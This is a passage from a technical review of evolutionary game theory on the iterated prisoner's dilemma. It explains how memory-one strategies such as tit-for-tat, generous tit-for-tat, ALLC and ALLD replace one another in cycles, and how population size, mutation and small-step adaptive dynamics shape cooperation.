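For memory(1,1) this gives 32 strategies, twice the number of corners, because the strategy at each corner can open with cooperation or defection. Memory(1,2) and memory(2,1) have 1,024 strategies each, and memory(2,2) has 262,144. Mathieu and Delahaye's simulator could handle up to about 6,000 strategies at once. Running the two classes of 1,024 together required about 4 million matches of 1,000 rounds each.

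In the evolutionary competitions, each strategy usually started with 100 players, and its numbers in each later generation were proportional to its score. There were no mutations, so a strategy that died out couldn't return. ALLD scored well in round-robin tournaments but did poorly in the evolutionary competitions, because the strategies it exploited soon disappeared. In the competition among the 32 memory(1,1) strategies, GRIM, TFT and WSLS all did well.

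GRIM's success shows how much such results depend on error-free play. Two GRIM players average 3 each without errors, but only 1.04 at the 1% error rate of Zhang and colleagues' control run. A ranking from error-free tournaments therefore can't predict the outcome on the grid, even for strategies that appear in both.

For classes too large to run in full, Mathieu and Delahaye drew random samples. One experiment had 5,021 strategies: 1,250 from each of memory(2,2), memory(3,3), memory(4,4) and memory(5,5), plus 21 named strategies. Across twenty repetitions, the best average ranks went to three strategies they had found using smaller complete classes. One of the three plays TFT until the co-player defects twice in a row, then always defects. The three strategies did well against a varied field, but memory(5,5) alone contains about 6 × 10³⁰⁹ strategies, and a sample of 1,250 will almost certainly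 miss any specific strategy that could exploit them.

### Near-copies and gaps

A list of strategies can also include the same behaviour more than once, because some strategies with different descriptions behave identically in error-free play. ALLD appears four times in memory(1,1), since a player who never cooperates never uses the entries for what to do after cooperating. ALLC also appears four times, since it never uses the entries for what to do after defecting. Each therefore starts an evolutionary competition with 400 of the 3,200 players, while TFT starts with 100. Mathieu and Delahaye kept the duplicates because they made very little difference to the results and were almost impossible to remove from larger classes.

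In a model with mutations, copies have a lasting effect because they keep reappearing. Suppose that strategy A has k identical copies and competes with a single strategy B. Mutants of type A then appear k times as often among B players, while the chance that a B mutant replaces A stays the same. In the rare-mutation limit, the ratio of time spent with A to time spent with B is

k × ρ_A/ρ_B

where ρ_A and ρ_B are the fixation probabilities of a single A mutant and a single B mutant. At a 1% error rate, (1,0,0,0.6) holds the population 24.8% of the time in a contest with ALLD alone. With four copies of (1,0,0,0.6) on the list, the copies together would hold it 57% of the time, although nobody's payoffs had changed.

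Once players make errors, no two strategies on the grid behave identically, but many are nearly the same. For instance, 180 of them have p_DD = 0 and p_CD below 1. Without errors, all 180 end up in permanent mutual defection against an ALLD player, whatever their other two probabilities are. A group this large can occupy the population for much of the time even if each member's share is small.

Similar strategies also split their family's abundance between them. The strategy (1,0,0,0.6) is one of several that play like WSLS, including (1,0,0,0.4) and (1,0,0,0.8), so its 11.5% share understates how common such play is. Zhang and colleagues interpret the low figure as a sign that each memory-one strategy is less effective against a diverse field. That may be true, but the share would probably also fall on a finer grid, because strategies such as (1,0,0,0.55) would take some of it. The total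 share for a region of the cube is a better measure. Baek and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reporting how often each of the four probabilities takes each value, which adds up the shares of all strategies with that value.

The gaps between grid points are harder to correct for. The grid goes straight from p_CC = 1 to p_CC = 0.8, which is a large change in behaviour because cooperating players use this entry in almost every round. Without errors, two (1,0,0,0.6) players earn 3 each. A mutant that differs only in having p_CC = 0.8 earns 2.58 against them, so selection opposes it strongly. The mutant would earn 2.83 with p_CC = 0.95 and 2.96 with p_CC = 0.99. The 0.99 mutant has a much better chance of spreading by drift, but it is not on the grid, so cooperative residents there are safe from a kind of gradual decline that can occur in the continuous space.

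## Why memory-one strategies keep replacing one another in cycles

No strategy on the grid held the population for more than 11.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "quasi-cyclical dominance", in which each strategy does well against some rivals and gives way to others. In the classic example, ALLD gives way to TFT, TFT to GTFT, GTFT to ALLC, and ALLC back to ALLD.

### The loop, one replacement at a time

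The table gives the row player's average payoff with Axelrod's values and an error rate of 1%. GTFT here forgives a defection with probability 0.2.

| | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against GTFT | Against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 1.030 | 1.069 | 1.843 | 4.940 |
| TFT | 1.020 | 2.250 | 2.933 | 3.009 |
| GTFT | 0.824 | 2.891 | 2.952 | 3.006 |
| ALLC | 0.040 | 2.960 | 2.966 | 2.990 |

A lone TFT player among ALLD residents earns a hundredth of a point less than they do, but in a population of 100, two TFT players each earn more than the residents. GTFT players cooperate with a defector in about a fifth of all rounds, so it takes 18 of them to earn more than the ALLD players.

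Once TFT fills the population, its players lose points to long runs of retaliation after each error. A GTFT mutant earns 2.891 against them, while they earn 2.25 against each other. An ALLC mutant earns even more, 2.960, so the population sometimes goes straight from TFT to ALLC.

Payoff differences hardly explain the third replacement, in which ALLC takes over from GTFT. GTFT residents earn 2.952 from each other, while an ALLC mutant earns 2.966 from them because ALLC never retaliates against an accidental defection. When ALLC is common, the advantage reverses, with GTFT earning 3.006 and ALLC 2.990. These differences are so small that which of the two takes over is mostly a matter of chance. Without errors, both strategies earn 3.

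The last step needs little explanation. An ALLD mutant earns 4.940 from ALLC residents, who earn 2.990 from each other.

These are the resulting fixation probabilities for a population of 100 with β = 1, where a neutral mutant takes over 1 time in 100:

| Replacement | Chance that one mutant succeeds | Chance for the reverse replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD by TFT | 1 in 13 | 1 in 10²⁶ |
| TFT by GTFT | 1 in 2.1 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁴ |
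| GTFT by ALLC | 1 in 82 | 1 in 75 |
| ALLC by ALLD | 1 in 1.2 | 1 in 6 × 10⁶⁴ |

Three of the replacements are practically irreversible. GTFT and ALLC replace each other about equally easily. But an ALLC population seldom returns to GTFT, because an ALLD mutant is 65 times as likely as a GTFT mutant to succeed in it.

### Indirect invasion

ALLD almost never replaces GTFT directly. With the settings above, a single ALLD mutant among GTFT residents takes over about once in 8 × 10²⁰ attempts. But GTFT populations do end in defection through indirect invasion, in which a harmless mutant, ALLC, spreads by drift and ALLD then exploits it.

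The argument was made before GTFT became well known. *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1988) credits the version for TFT to Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein, who published it in 1984.

ALLC doesn't have to take over completely first. Suppose that a share y of the residents play ALLC, the rest play TFT, and nobody makes errors. All residents earn 3, whatever the mix. An ALLD mutant earns 5 from each ALLC player and 1 from each TFT player, so it can invade if

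5y + (1 − y) > 3

which means that y must exceed 1/2. If the other residents play GTFT with forgiveness probability x, an ALLD mutant earns 1 + 4x from each of them. At x = 0.2 it can invade once ALLC's share exceeds 37.5%, and at x = 1/3 a share of 25% is enough. A forgiving population copes better with errors, but less drift is enough to expose it to defectors.

The rare-mutation chain leaves out this shortcut, because there ALLC has to fill the whole population before an ALLD mutant can appear.

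### Which strategies selection cannot displace

Indirect invasion matters for the whole cube, not only for these four strategies. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, call a strategy evolutionarily robust if selection favours no rare mutant in a population that uses it. They worked out which memory-one strategies are robust in a large population under strong selection, with vanishingly rare errors.

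Almost no strategy in the interior of the cube can resist every nearby mutant. The proof considers a mutant whose probabilities differ from the resident's by a small shift η. To a first approximation, the mutant's advantage is η times a constant that depends on the resident. The mutant therefore gains from a small positive shift if the constant is positive, and from a small negative shift if it is negative. Both directions are available in the interior, so some mutant always gains unless the constant is zero. On the cube's surface, one direction may be unavailable because no probability can go above 1 or below 0.

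The only interior strategies that are exceptions to this argument are the equalizers, which fix the co-player's payoff. Every mutant earns the same against an equalizer as the equalizer earns against itself, so selection doesn't oppose any mutant. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, drift removed equalizers so quickly that populations spent less than 0.01% of their time with them.

All other robust strategies lie on the surface and belong to exactly one of three types:

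| Type | Defining entries | Further conditions with Axelrod's payoffs | Robust strategies on the 1,296-point grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-cooperators | p_CC = 1 | p_DC < 1.5(1 − p_CD) and p_DD < 1 − p_CD | 51 |
| Self-defectors | p_DD = 0 | p_DC < 0.5(1 − p_CC) and p_DC < 0.25(1 − p_CD) | 28 |
| Self-alternators | p_CD = 0 and p_DC = 1 | p_CC < 0.8 and p_DD < 0.6 | 8 |

Two self-alternators take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5. The conditions for self-cooperators also define partner strategies, but only 51 of the grid's 77 partners are robust self-cooperators. The other 26 are ruled out because they also have the defining entries of a second type. Of these, 22 have p_DD = 0, including TFT and GRIM, and with rare errors, two players using such a strategy sometimes get stuck in mutual defection. The remaining four are (1,0,1,q) with q from 0.2 to 0.8, and two players using one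 of them sometimes get stuck taking turns exploiting each other. In both cases, a strategy that reliably returns to cooperation can invade. The counts assume that every strategy in the cube can appear as a mutant, and are only a rough guide to a population of 100 with 1% errors.

Even robust strategies can be replaced through drift by others of the same type. GTFT and ALLC are both self-cooperators, but GTFT is robust if it isn't too generous, while ALLC is not. A cooperative population can therefore drift across the face p_CC = 1 until it reaches a part that ALLD can invade. Drift can also end defection. TFT is the only strategy that satisfies the defining entries of all three types. Without errors, it can enter an ALLD population by drift because both strategies defect there, and it gains as soon as two TFT players meet.

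Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations with mutants drawn uniformly from the cube. More than 97% of the time, the resident strategy was within 0.01 of one of the three types.

### Cycles in simulated populations

The earliest of these studies modeled infinite populations. In 1988 Nowak and Sigmund applied replicator dynamics to strategies defined by the probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after a co-player's cooperation, and after a co-player's defection. Even these simple strategies produced periodic oscillations and heteroclinic cycles, in which the population stays close to one strategy for a long time, then moves quickly to the next.

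Their best-known simulation, published in 1992, supports only part of the loop. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, which is based on interviews with both researchers, they let 100 randomly chosen reactive strategies compete. Generous strategies always won the first runs, but Nowak's home-made random number generator had been producing TFT too often. With a correct generator, the population consistently ended up at ALLD. When they made TFT 1% of the initial population, ALLD still dominated for about 100 generations, until its players had nearly run out of cooperators to exploit. TFT then spread, and after about 300 generations GTFT had replaced it.

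The payoff table suggests why such a small share of TFT was enough. In an infinite population with 1% errors, TFT spreads among ALLD players once its share exceeds 0.8%, whereas GTFT needs 16%. Sigmund compared TFT to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out. But the simulation stopped at GTFT, so it showed how defection gives way to generosity but not the reverse. Sigmund told Discover that such an "end of history" occurs only when the set of strategies is limited.

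In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund moved on to strategies that use both players' last moves. The strategies' shares and the level of cooperation kept oscillating, sometimes periodically and sometimes chaotically. Small, repeated invasion attempts by mutants could keep a population oscillating when it would otherwise have settled down. Adding GTFT raised the level of cooperation and could produce long periods of stability.

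*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) includes chance in its model. Its finite populations cycle through three strategies, from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who alone switches away from it earns strictly less, yet the population's long-run average composition can be concentrated entirely on TFT.

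Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010) adopt this model in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*. Each pair plays ten rounds with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1, and TFT players lose a small "complexity cost" c for remembering the co-player's last move. Over ten rounds, an ALLD player gets 10 against another ALLD player and 14 against a TFT player. A TFT player gets 9.1 − c against an ALLD player and 30 − c against another TFT player.

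The average can favour TFT because a strategy's share of time depends on how long it lasts each time it takes over. The effect is easy to reproduce in the infinitely repeated game with Axelrod's payoffs, N = 100, β = 1 and rare mutations:

| | Share of time with ALLD | Share of time with TFT | Share of time with ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 1% errors | 81% | 12% | 7% |

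Without errors, ALLC can replace TFT only by drift, and it takes an average of 100 ALLC mutants before one takes over. By comparison, about one in ten TFT mutants takes over an ALLD population. With errors, selection favours ALLC among TFT players, and half of ALLC mutants take over. TFT then disappears quickly, and ALLD becomes the longest-lasting strategy. The complexity cost also gives ALLC an advantage over TFT, so a high enough cost should reduce TFT's share in the same way.

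The same loop therefore appears in a population that almost always cooperates and in one that almost always defects. Baek and colleagues found this loop in a donation game with the four deterministic reactive strategies, where the population played ALLD 61.9% of the time. They explain that ALLD lasts longest because no single mutant has an advantage among ALLD players, whereas a single mutant can have one among TFT or ALLC players. Their loop also had a side branch in which anti-tit-for-tat replaced ALLC and then usually lost to ALLD.

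All these results depend on which strategies can appear. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), for example, can break the loop because it exploits ALLC and so resists drift towards it. Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 paper reports that WSLS did unexpectedly well in simulations with mutation.

### Loops without cycles

If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a population with all three does not necessarily cycle. Kim, Roh and Son (2014) give a counterexample in *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games*. They studied the 32 deterministic memory-one strategies, counting different opening moves separately, and removed seven that duplicated the behaviour of others. They discarded the first 24 rounds, then calculated payoffs over 24 error-free rounds with Axelrod's values. For each pair of the remaining 25 strategies, they used replicator dynamics to determine whether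 one always displaced the other.

The resulting network of wins and losses contained several loops, all of which passed through the same strategy, (0,1,0,0) with a cooperative first move. After the first round, this strategy cooperates only if it cooperated and its opponent defected in the previous round. ALLD therefore exploits it in every round, and it exploits ALLC in every round after the first. When Kim and colleagues removed this strategy, all the loops disappeared.

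They also started a population with equal shares of all 25 strategies. It settled down smoothly, with no oscillation:

| Strategy | Final share |
|---|---|
| GRIM | 65.5% |
| TFT | 14.9% |
| WSLS | 11.5% |
| (1,0,1,1) | 7.5% |
| ALLC | 0.6% |

The strategy that the loops depended on had declined too quickly to have any effect. Kim and colleagues could produce oscillations only by choosing three strategies that formed a loop and starting them in suitable proportions. Their model has no mutation, and recurring mutants could change the outcome.

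Even when only three strategies compete, each beating one of the others as in rock-paper-scissors, a lasting cycle isn't guaranteed. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, a review by Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014), describes how an infinite, well-mixed population may follow a heteroclinic cycle, settle into regular oscillations, stay on whatever orbit it started on, or come to rest at a stable mixture of all three strategies. The outcome depends on how strategies displace one another and how often they mutate. In a finite population without mutation, two of the three strategies eventually die out, typically after a time proportional to the population's size.

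Finite populations can also keep cycling when the equations for an infinite population predict that the cycles will die out. Bladon and colleagues studied cases in which those equations predict that ALLC, ALLD and TFT will spiral into a stable mixture. In a finite population, random events keep pushing the strategies' shares away from that mixture, and the spiral turns these disturbances into sustained oscillations between cooperation and defection, which physicists call quasi-cycles. Bladon and colleagues detected them with the power spectrum, which measures how strongly the shares fluctuate at each frequency. A peak at a nonzero frequency indicates a typical period.

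### Defining and measuring quasi-cyclical dominance

Zhang and colleagues use "quasi-cyclical" differently, for a sequence of residents in which each strategy can displace some of the others but not all. Random turnover can also fit that description, so a useful definition needs two conditions. First, no strategy holds the population permanently. Second, the replacements have a direction, meaning that over a long time some strategy i gives way to j more often than j gives way to i. The "quasi" allows for a random order, with loops of different lengths and no fixed period.

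The rare-mutation chain provides a test of the second condition. Let ξ_i be the share of time with resident i, and m_ij the probability that the next mutant replaces i with j. The net flow from i to j is

ξ_i m_ij − ξ_j m_ji

The first term is the long-run rate at which j replaces i, and the second is the rate at which i replaces j. If the net flow is zero for every pair, there is no cycling, however often the resident changes. The sequence of residents then has the same statistics forwards and backwards. With only two strategies, the net flow is always zero because the population must switch back to i before it can switch from i to j again.

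For ALLD, TFT and ALLC at 1% errors, the calculation looks like this:

| Resident and successor | Share of time with the resident | Chance that the next mutant makes this replacement | Flow per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD, then TFT | 81.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| TFT, then ALLC | 12.0% | 25.1% | 3.0% |
| ALLC, then ALLD | 7.0% | 43.1% | 3.0% |

The flows in the opposite direction are all smaller than 10⁻¹⁶, so practically every replacement follows the loop. The three flows are equal because the population can't enter a state more often than it leaves it. A complete circuit takes 33 mutants on average, with a standard deviation of 27, so the timing varies widely even though the order is regular.

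When GTFT with x = 0.2 is added, the population plays GTFT 76% of the time, ALLD 21%, ALLC 2% and TFT 1.6%. The population still cycles, returning to ALLD about once every 177 mutants, and slightly more than half of the cycles pass through GTFT. GTFT is so common because other strategies can replace it only by drift.

A cycle therefore can't be detected from abundances alone. Here one strategy is resident at least three quarters of the time, yet the replacements follow a clear direction. When β is 0, payoffs have no effect, so every mutant takes over with probability 1/N and all strategies are equally abundant. The resident still keeps changing, but there is no cycle because every net flow is zero.

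Another test needs no abundances, only payoffs. For a loop of strategies, one can multiply the replacement probabilities in one direction and divide by their product in the other direction. If the ratio differs from 1 for any loop, at least one net flow in the chain must be different from zero, a result known as Kolmogorov's criterion. With the learning rule used here and average payoffs, the ratio of two fixation probabilities given earlier makes this

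exp((βN/2) × the sum of the newcomers' margins)

A newcomer's margin is what it earns against the old resident minus what the resident earns against it. Each strategy's payoff against itself cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In this game, the margin equals T − S times the amount by which the resident's cooperation rate exceeds the newcomer's, so it is positive only when the newcomer cooperates less often than the resident.

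In the loop from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, TFT has a margin of −0.049 over ALLD, ALLC has −0.049 over TFT, and ALLD has 4.9 over ALLC. These margins sum to 4.802, so the ratio is e²⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴. The loop's direction comes almost entirely from ALLD's exploitation of ALLC.

Zhang and colleagues did not report either test. They give abundances and average cooperation rates for both the ten well-known strategies and the 1,296-strategy grid. They describe the dominance as quasi-cyclical because several strategies have comparable abundances and none does well against all the others. Their method already computes the full matrix of replacement probabilities and its stationary distribution, so they could have measured the cycling from the net flows, with one subtraction for each of the grid's 839,160 pairs of strategies.

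Their claim is still correct in a minimal sense, because ALLD, TFT and ALLC are all on the grid, and one loop with a ratio other than 1 is enough to prove that some net flow exists. How much of the turnover on the grid is cyclical remains unknown. Much of it could be near-neutral replacement among similar strategies, such as (1,0,0,0.6) and its neighbours, with no overall direction. The sum of the absolute net flows divided by the total rate of replacement would measure the cyclical share. This ratio is 99% for the four strategies of the classic loop and 0% for a population without selection.

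## How population size and mutation change the cycles

Those figures are for one evolutionary process, with 100 players, very rare mutations, and every strategy equally likely to appear as a mutant. Under a different process, the same strategies may cycle less or not at all. In some games where a population of 100 swings between cooperation and defection, a population of 1,000 with frequent mutations cooperates almost all the time.

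### Large populations with frequent mutation

Nowak studied this effect in the donation game. In each generation, every player picks one random partner, and both add their average payoff from an infinitely repeated game to their totals. All players then update at once. Each player mutates with probability μ. Otherwise, the player compares payoffs with a random role model and may copy its strategy, with a probability given by the same function as in Zhang and colleagues' model. Because players chose one partner each instead of playing everyone, simulations of up to 100,000 players were practical. Raising the number of chosen partners to 100 made no visible difference.

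Mutants come mostly from near the edges of the cube. Each of a mutant's four probabilities is equally likely to be ε, 1 − ε or a random number between the two, where ε = 0.0001.

Nowak examined the oscillations in a game with b = 1 and c = 0.95, where two cooperators earn only 0.05 each per round and a defector earns 1 from a cooperator. A population entered the "cooperative state" when its cooperation rate rose above 90% and left it when the rate fell below 70%. It entered the "defective state" when the rate fell below 10% and left it when the rate rose above 30%. The gaps between these thresholds keep small fluctuations from counting as transitions. Each run lasted 100 million generations.

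Populations of 100 oscillated between cooperation and defection. At β = 100, they spent the most time cooperating when μ was about 0.014, but populations of 1,000 cooperated much more, and over a much wider range of μ. They cooperated nearly all the time when μ was between about 0.005 and 0.05, and over 90% of the time when it was as low as 0.0003. Below 0.0001, they spent more time defecting than cooperating. Above 0.05, mutation overwhelmed selection, and cooperation stayed at an intermediate level.

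Cooperation remained high in populations of 1,000 or 10,000 players even when the cost-to-benefit ratio rose to 0.997, but it collapsed at 0.998. The larger populations did better near the limit. With b = 1, each player in a cooperating pair gains 1 − c per round, while a player who defects against a cooperator gains an extra c. At c = 0.997, these amounts are 0.003 and 0.997. Nowak points out that stronger selection multiplies both amounts without changing their ratio, so larger populations are needed as c approaches b.

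These measurements track the level of cooperation, not the net flows between strategies. They show that the swings between cooperation and defection can almost disappear, but cooperative strategies may still replace one another.

### How long each phase lasts

Mutation affects the two phases differently. Nowak measured how long populations stayed in each state at c = 0.95 and β = 10, which is weaker selection than in the results above. When mutations were very rare, a defective spell lasted about 80,000 generations in a population of 1,000 and 270,000 in a population of 100. A defective spell ends when a few players with strategies similar to TFT appear and do well by cooperating with one another, which happens sooner when there are more mutants. At a μ of about 0.005, defective spells lasted only a few hundred generations.

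Cooperative spells usually end when reciprocators drift towards ALLC and become too lenient. In a population of 100, more mutation only shortened these spells. In a population of 1,000, they were longest at a mutation rate (μ) of about 0.0003, lasting about 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as when mutations were very rare. Nowak attributes this to mutation keeping strategies diverse in large populations, which slows the drift to ALLC.

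For example, suppose 1% of players are defectors and everyone else plays either ALLC or GTFT with a forgiveness probability of 0.04. With c = 0.95, an ALLC player loses 0.95 per round against a defector, while a GTFT player loses 0.038. Averaged over all opponents, the ALLC player earns about 0.009 less. Without defectors, the two would earn almost the same, and ALLC could spread by drift. A small, steady supply of defectors therefore protects cooperation, provided they don't take over.

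Cooperation rises more because defective spells get shorter than because cooperative spells get longer. In a population of 1,000 with very rare mutations, cooperative spells lasted about 20,000 generations and defective spells about 80,000. If the two simply alternated, the population would cooperate about 20% of the time. Making cooperative spells 2.5 times as long would raise this to 38%. Cutting defective spells to 500 generations instead would raise it to 98%.

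Selection can also be too strong for cooperation. If players almost never copy someone who earns less, a defecting population is unlikely to escape through drift and needs more mutants to do so. At β = 10,000, populations of 100 spent at most about 15% of their time in the cooperative state, and populations of 1,000 cooperated reliably only in a narrow range of high mutation rates.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) found a similar effect of population size in a model with three genotypes, each a single mutation away from the others. Small populations cycled between cooperation and defection, while large ones settled into a stable mixture in which cooperation predominated. The supply of mutants also mattered. Reciprocity never arose spontaneously in the study's evolving robots, but it persisted in all 15 simulations when the researchers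 added an average of one reciprocator per generation.

### Which mutants have to appear

Frequent mutation helps only if it produces the right strategies. Nowak varied α, the chance that a probability is set to ε, which is also the chance that it is set to 1 − ε. These are the results for memory-one strategies across a wide range of two-player games:

| α | Mutants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drawn uniformly from the cube | Many games stay below the maximum payoff |
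| 0.1 | Slightly biased towards the edges | Many games reach it |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Strongly biased towards the edges | Reliable in prisoner's dilemmas |
| 0.5 | Corners only | Most prisoner's dilemmas stay below it |

The partner conditions may explain why both extremes fail. In the donation game, a strategy deters steady defectors only if p_DD is below (b/c − 1)(1 − p_CD), which is at most 0.053 at c/b = 0.95. Its users also need p_CC close to 1 to keep cooperating. About one in 1,900 uniformly drawn mutants has p_CC above 0.99 and p_DD below 0.053, compared with about one in eight when α is 1/3. At c/b = 0.997, the limit on p_DD drops to 0.003, and about one in 33,000 uniformly drawn mutants qualifies, compared with about one in nine when α is 1/3.

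Corner strategies satisfy these two requirements often enough, but they exclude p_DD values such as 0.04. WSLS has a p_DD near 1, so ALLD averages about 0.5 against it, ten times the reward for mutual cooperation at c = 0.95. GRIM and TFT deter ALLD, but errors undermine cooperation between two GRIM players or two TFT players.

The noise floor ε matters for a similar reason. If each entry must lie between ε and 1 − ε, the most forgiving GTFT strategy that still deters defection has an entry of 1 − ε after cooperation and 1 − c/b − ε after defection. Two players who use it cooperate in a share of rounds equal to

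1 − ε/(1 − c/b)

At c/b = 0.95, this is 99.8% for ε = 0.0001, but only 80% for ε = 0.01. In Nowak's simulations, raising ε to about 0.01 reduced payoffs in some games, especially prisoner's dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues also used an error rate of 1%, but Axelrod's payoffs are far less demanding than those of a donation game with c/b = 0.95.

### Two earlier studies of mutation rates

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* had already reported that intermediate mutation rates increase cooperation. For memory-one strategies, earlier work had found high levels of cooperation only if b was more than twice c, but with intermediate mutation rates, cooperation was high even if b was only slightly larger than c. One reason is that mutation creates diversity, which makes defection less stable.

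In that study, every player played every other, which limited the simulations to 100 players with memory-one strategies and 200 with reactive ones. It drew mutants uniformly from the whole strategy space, so the runs had to be much longer. Nowak's results also show that an intermediate mutation rate is best, but with a higher and wider peak in large populations. In one comparison, with memory-two strategies and a cost-to-benefit ratio of 20/21, the median payoff was 54% of the maximum for 100 players, 97% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000.

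According to *When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?*, the variation that mutation creates among players usually benefits ALLD players most. In the paper's simulations, cooperative strategies could still invade at intermediate mutation rates because of how their users fared against the descendants of mutants. But the additional cooperation did not come from players triggering reciprocity, so a higher cooperation rate is not always evidence of reciprocity.

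*Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* seems to contradict these findings, because cooperation gave way to defection in its populations as the mutation rate rose. Its players used Axelrod's payoffs and had five genes, including one for the first move. At every birth, each gene could mutate to a new, uniformly drawn value. With 1% of players replaced after every round, the switch to defection came at a mutation rate of about 1.5% per gene in well-mixed populations and about 2.5% when offspring stayed near their parents.

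Converting these per-gene rates to rates per offspring removes most of the contradiction. A rate of 1.5% for each of five genes means that about 7% of offspring have at least one mutation, close to the 5% at which mutation began to overwhelm selection in Nowak's large populations. Even at 0.1% per gene, one of the study's lower rates, about 0.5% of offspring have a mutation, which is at the lower end of the range in which Nowak found nearly constant cooperation. The two studies therefore give roughly the same rate above which mutation destroys cooperation.

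More frequent replacement had the same effect as more mutation. At a replacement rate of 1%, two players meet for about 50 rounds on average before one dies. Faster turnover leaves less time for reciprocity and makes partners less predictable. When the researchers alternated the mutation rate between low and high values during a run, the population switched between cooperation and defection. Changing conditions can therefore cause swings even in a population that would settle down under constant conditions.

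The study is less informative about cycles that arise on their own. It followed the ancestors of a randomly chosen player and averaged over 80 runs. Since the runs would not cycle in step, averaging would hide most oscillations. The typical strategy it reports for well-mixed cooperators, (0.89, 0.25, 0.25, 0.36), is also an average, and few players may have used anything like it. The study does mention repeated invasions by defectors, with p_DD drifting between invasions.

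### Mutation by small steps

In all these models, a mutant can be very different from its parent. García and Traulsen found less cooperation when mutations between deterministic strategies changed one response at a time. Adaptive dynamics assumes that mutations are infinitesimally small. The whole population uses one strategy until the nearby mutant with the greatest advantage takes over. Repeating this step moves the population smoothly through the cube.

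Let A(m, p) be the payoff of a mutant with strategy m against residents with strategy p. The first entry then changes at the rate

dp_CC/dt = ∂A(m, p)/∂m_CC, evaluated at m = p

and the other three entries follow the same rule. Together, the four rates form the payoff gradient, which points in the direction in which a small change raises a mutant's payoff fastest. The equations leave out chance and the arrival of very different mutants.

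Reactive strategies show how this works. Let p_C and p_D be the probabilities of cooperating after the co-player's cooperation and defection, and let r = p_C − p_D. If a mutant cooperates a little more often, each additional act of cooperation costs c and makes the resident co-player cooperate r times more, which is worth br. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use this argument to show that more cooperation pays only if r exceeds c/b. In a population with a single strategy, their formulas reduce to

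dp_C/dt = k(r − c/b) p_D

dp_D/dt = k(r − c/b)(1 − p_C)

where k is positive and the same in both equations. This movement is always at right angles to the line between the population and TFT, so the population follows an arc of a circle around TFT. Its distance from TFT decides much of what happens:

- If the distance is more than 1 − c/b, cooperation falls until the population defects.
- If it is less than (1 − c/b)/√2, cooperation rises until the population fully cooperates.
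- In between, the population may also stop at an equalizer, where r = c/b.

The population cannot follow a closed path, because it would have to reverse direction along its arc. Small mutations also make cooperation hard to reach when its cost c is close to its benefit b. At c/b = 0.997, all starting points on the reactive square lead to defection except those within 0.003 of TFT, which make up only 7 in a million. In Nowak's simulations, large populations cooperated at the same cost because mutants could be very different from their parents.

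Adding drift brings cycles back. Suppose c/b is 1/2 and everyone plays GTFT with a forgiveness probability of 0.3. Everyone cooperates, so selection barely affects forgiveness, and it may drift to 0.6. Then r is 0.4, which is below c/b, so selection takes the population along an arc to p_C = 0.4 and p_D = 0. Everyone now defects, so p_C is never used and can drift too. If it reaches 0.7, selection takes the population along a smaller arc back to GTFT with a forgiveness probability of 0.3. If it only reaches a value between 0.5 and about 0.65, the population would first rise only as far as an equalizer.

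### Paths through the full cube

With all four probabilities, the paths are more complicated. The 6,561 paths that LaPorte and colleagues calculated for a donation game with c/b = 0.1 ended as follows:

| End point | Number of paths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation (p_CC = 1) | 1,835 | 28% |
| Full defection (p_DD = 0) | 1,375 | 21% |
| Elsewhere on the surface | 2,964 | 45% |
| Equalizers in the interior | 387 | 6% |

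The calculation stopped each path when it reached the surface, so it doesn't show later drift there. Even in this favourable game, cooperation was falling at 71% of the starting points, although it could rise again later.

Evolutionary paths cannot cross the set of counting strategies, which have p_CD = p_DC. Consider a mutant among such residents with a slightly higher p_CD and a p_DC lower by the same amount. In games between residents, CD and DC are equally common, and a resident responds to both in the same way. The mutant's extra cooperation after CD and reduced cooperation after DC therefore cancel out to a first approximation, leaving its payoff unchanged, so selection never pushes the population out of the set. This holds for any payoffs in a symmetric two-player game with two moves.

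The wall separates the side of the cube where p_CD is below p_DC, which contains TFT, from the side where p_CD is above p_DC. In the donation game, paths near the wall move toward it only where p_CC + p_DD exceeds p_CD + p_DC, so a population that starts away from the wall won't necessarily end up near it.

On the wall, cooperation can rise and fall several times, which never happens with reactive strategies. In an example from LaPorte and colleagues that starts at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0), cooperation rises, falls and then rises to 100%. From (0.667, 0.75, 0.75, 0), cooperation oscillates and settles at an intermediate level. Both paths circle the line of equalizers, and their oscillations are damped, unlike the continuing cycles in finite populations.

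### A symmetry between past and future

LaPorte and colleagues also found a symmetry that limits which cycles are possible in the donation game. Every strategy has a mirror image,

(1 − p_DD, 1 − p_DC, 1 − p_CD, 1 − p_CC)

which comes from swapping the names of cooperation and defection. ALLC and ALLD are mirror images, and TFT is its own. If a population can follow a certain path, another population can follow the mirror image of that path in the opposite direction. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, proved that the same holds for strategies with any fixed number of rounds of memory.

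The proof relies on three changes to the payoffs. Multiplying them all by −1 reverses every path, because selection now favours what it opposed before. Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change the paths. Swapping the names of the two moves then restores the original game, but only if R + P = T + S. With Axelrod's payoffs, these sums are 4 and 5, so the result doesn't apply to the game that Zhang and colleagues studied.

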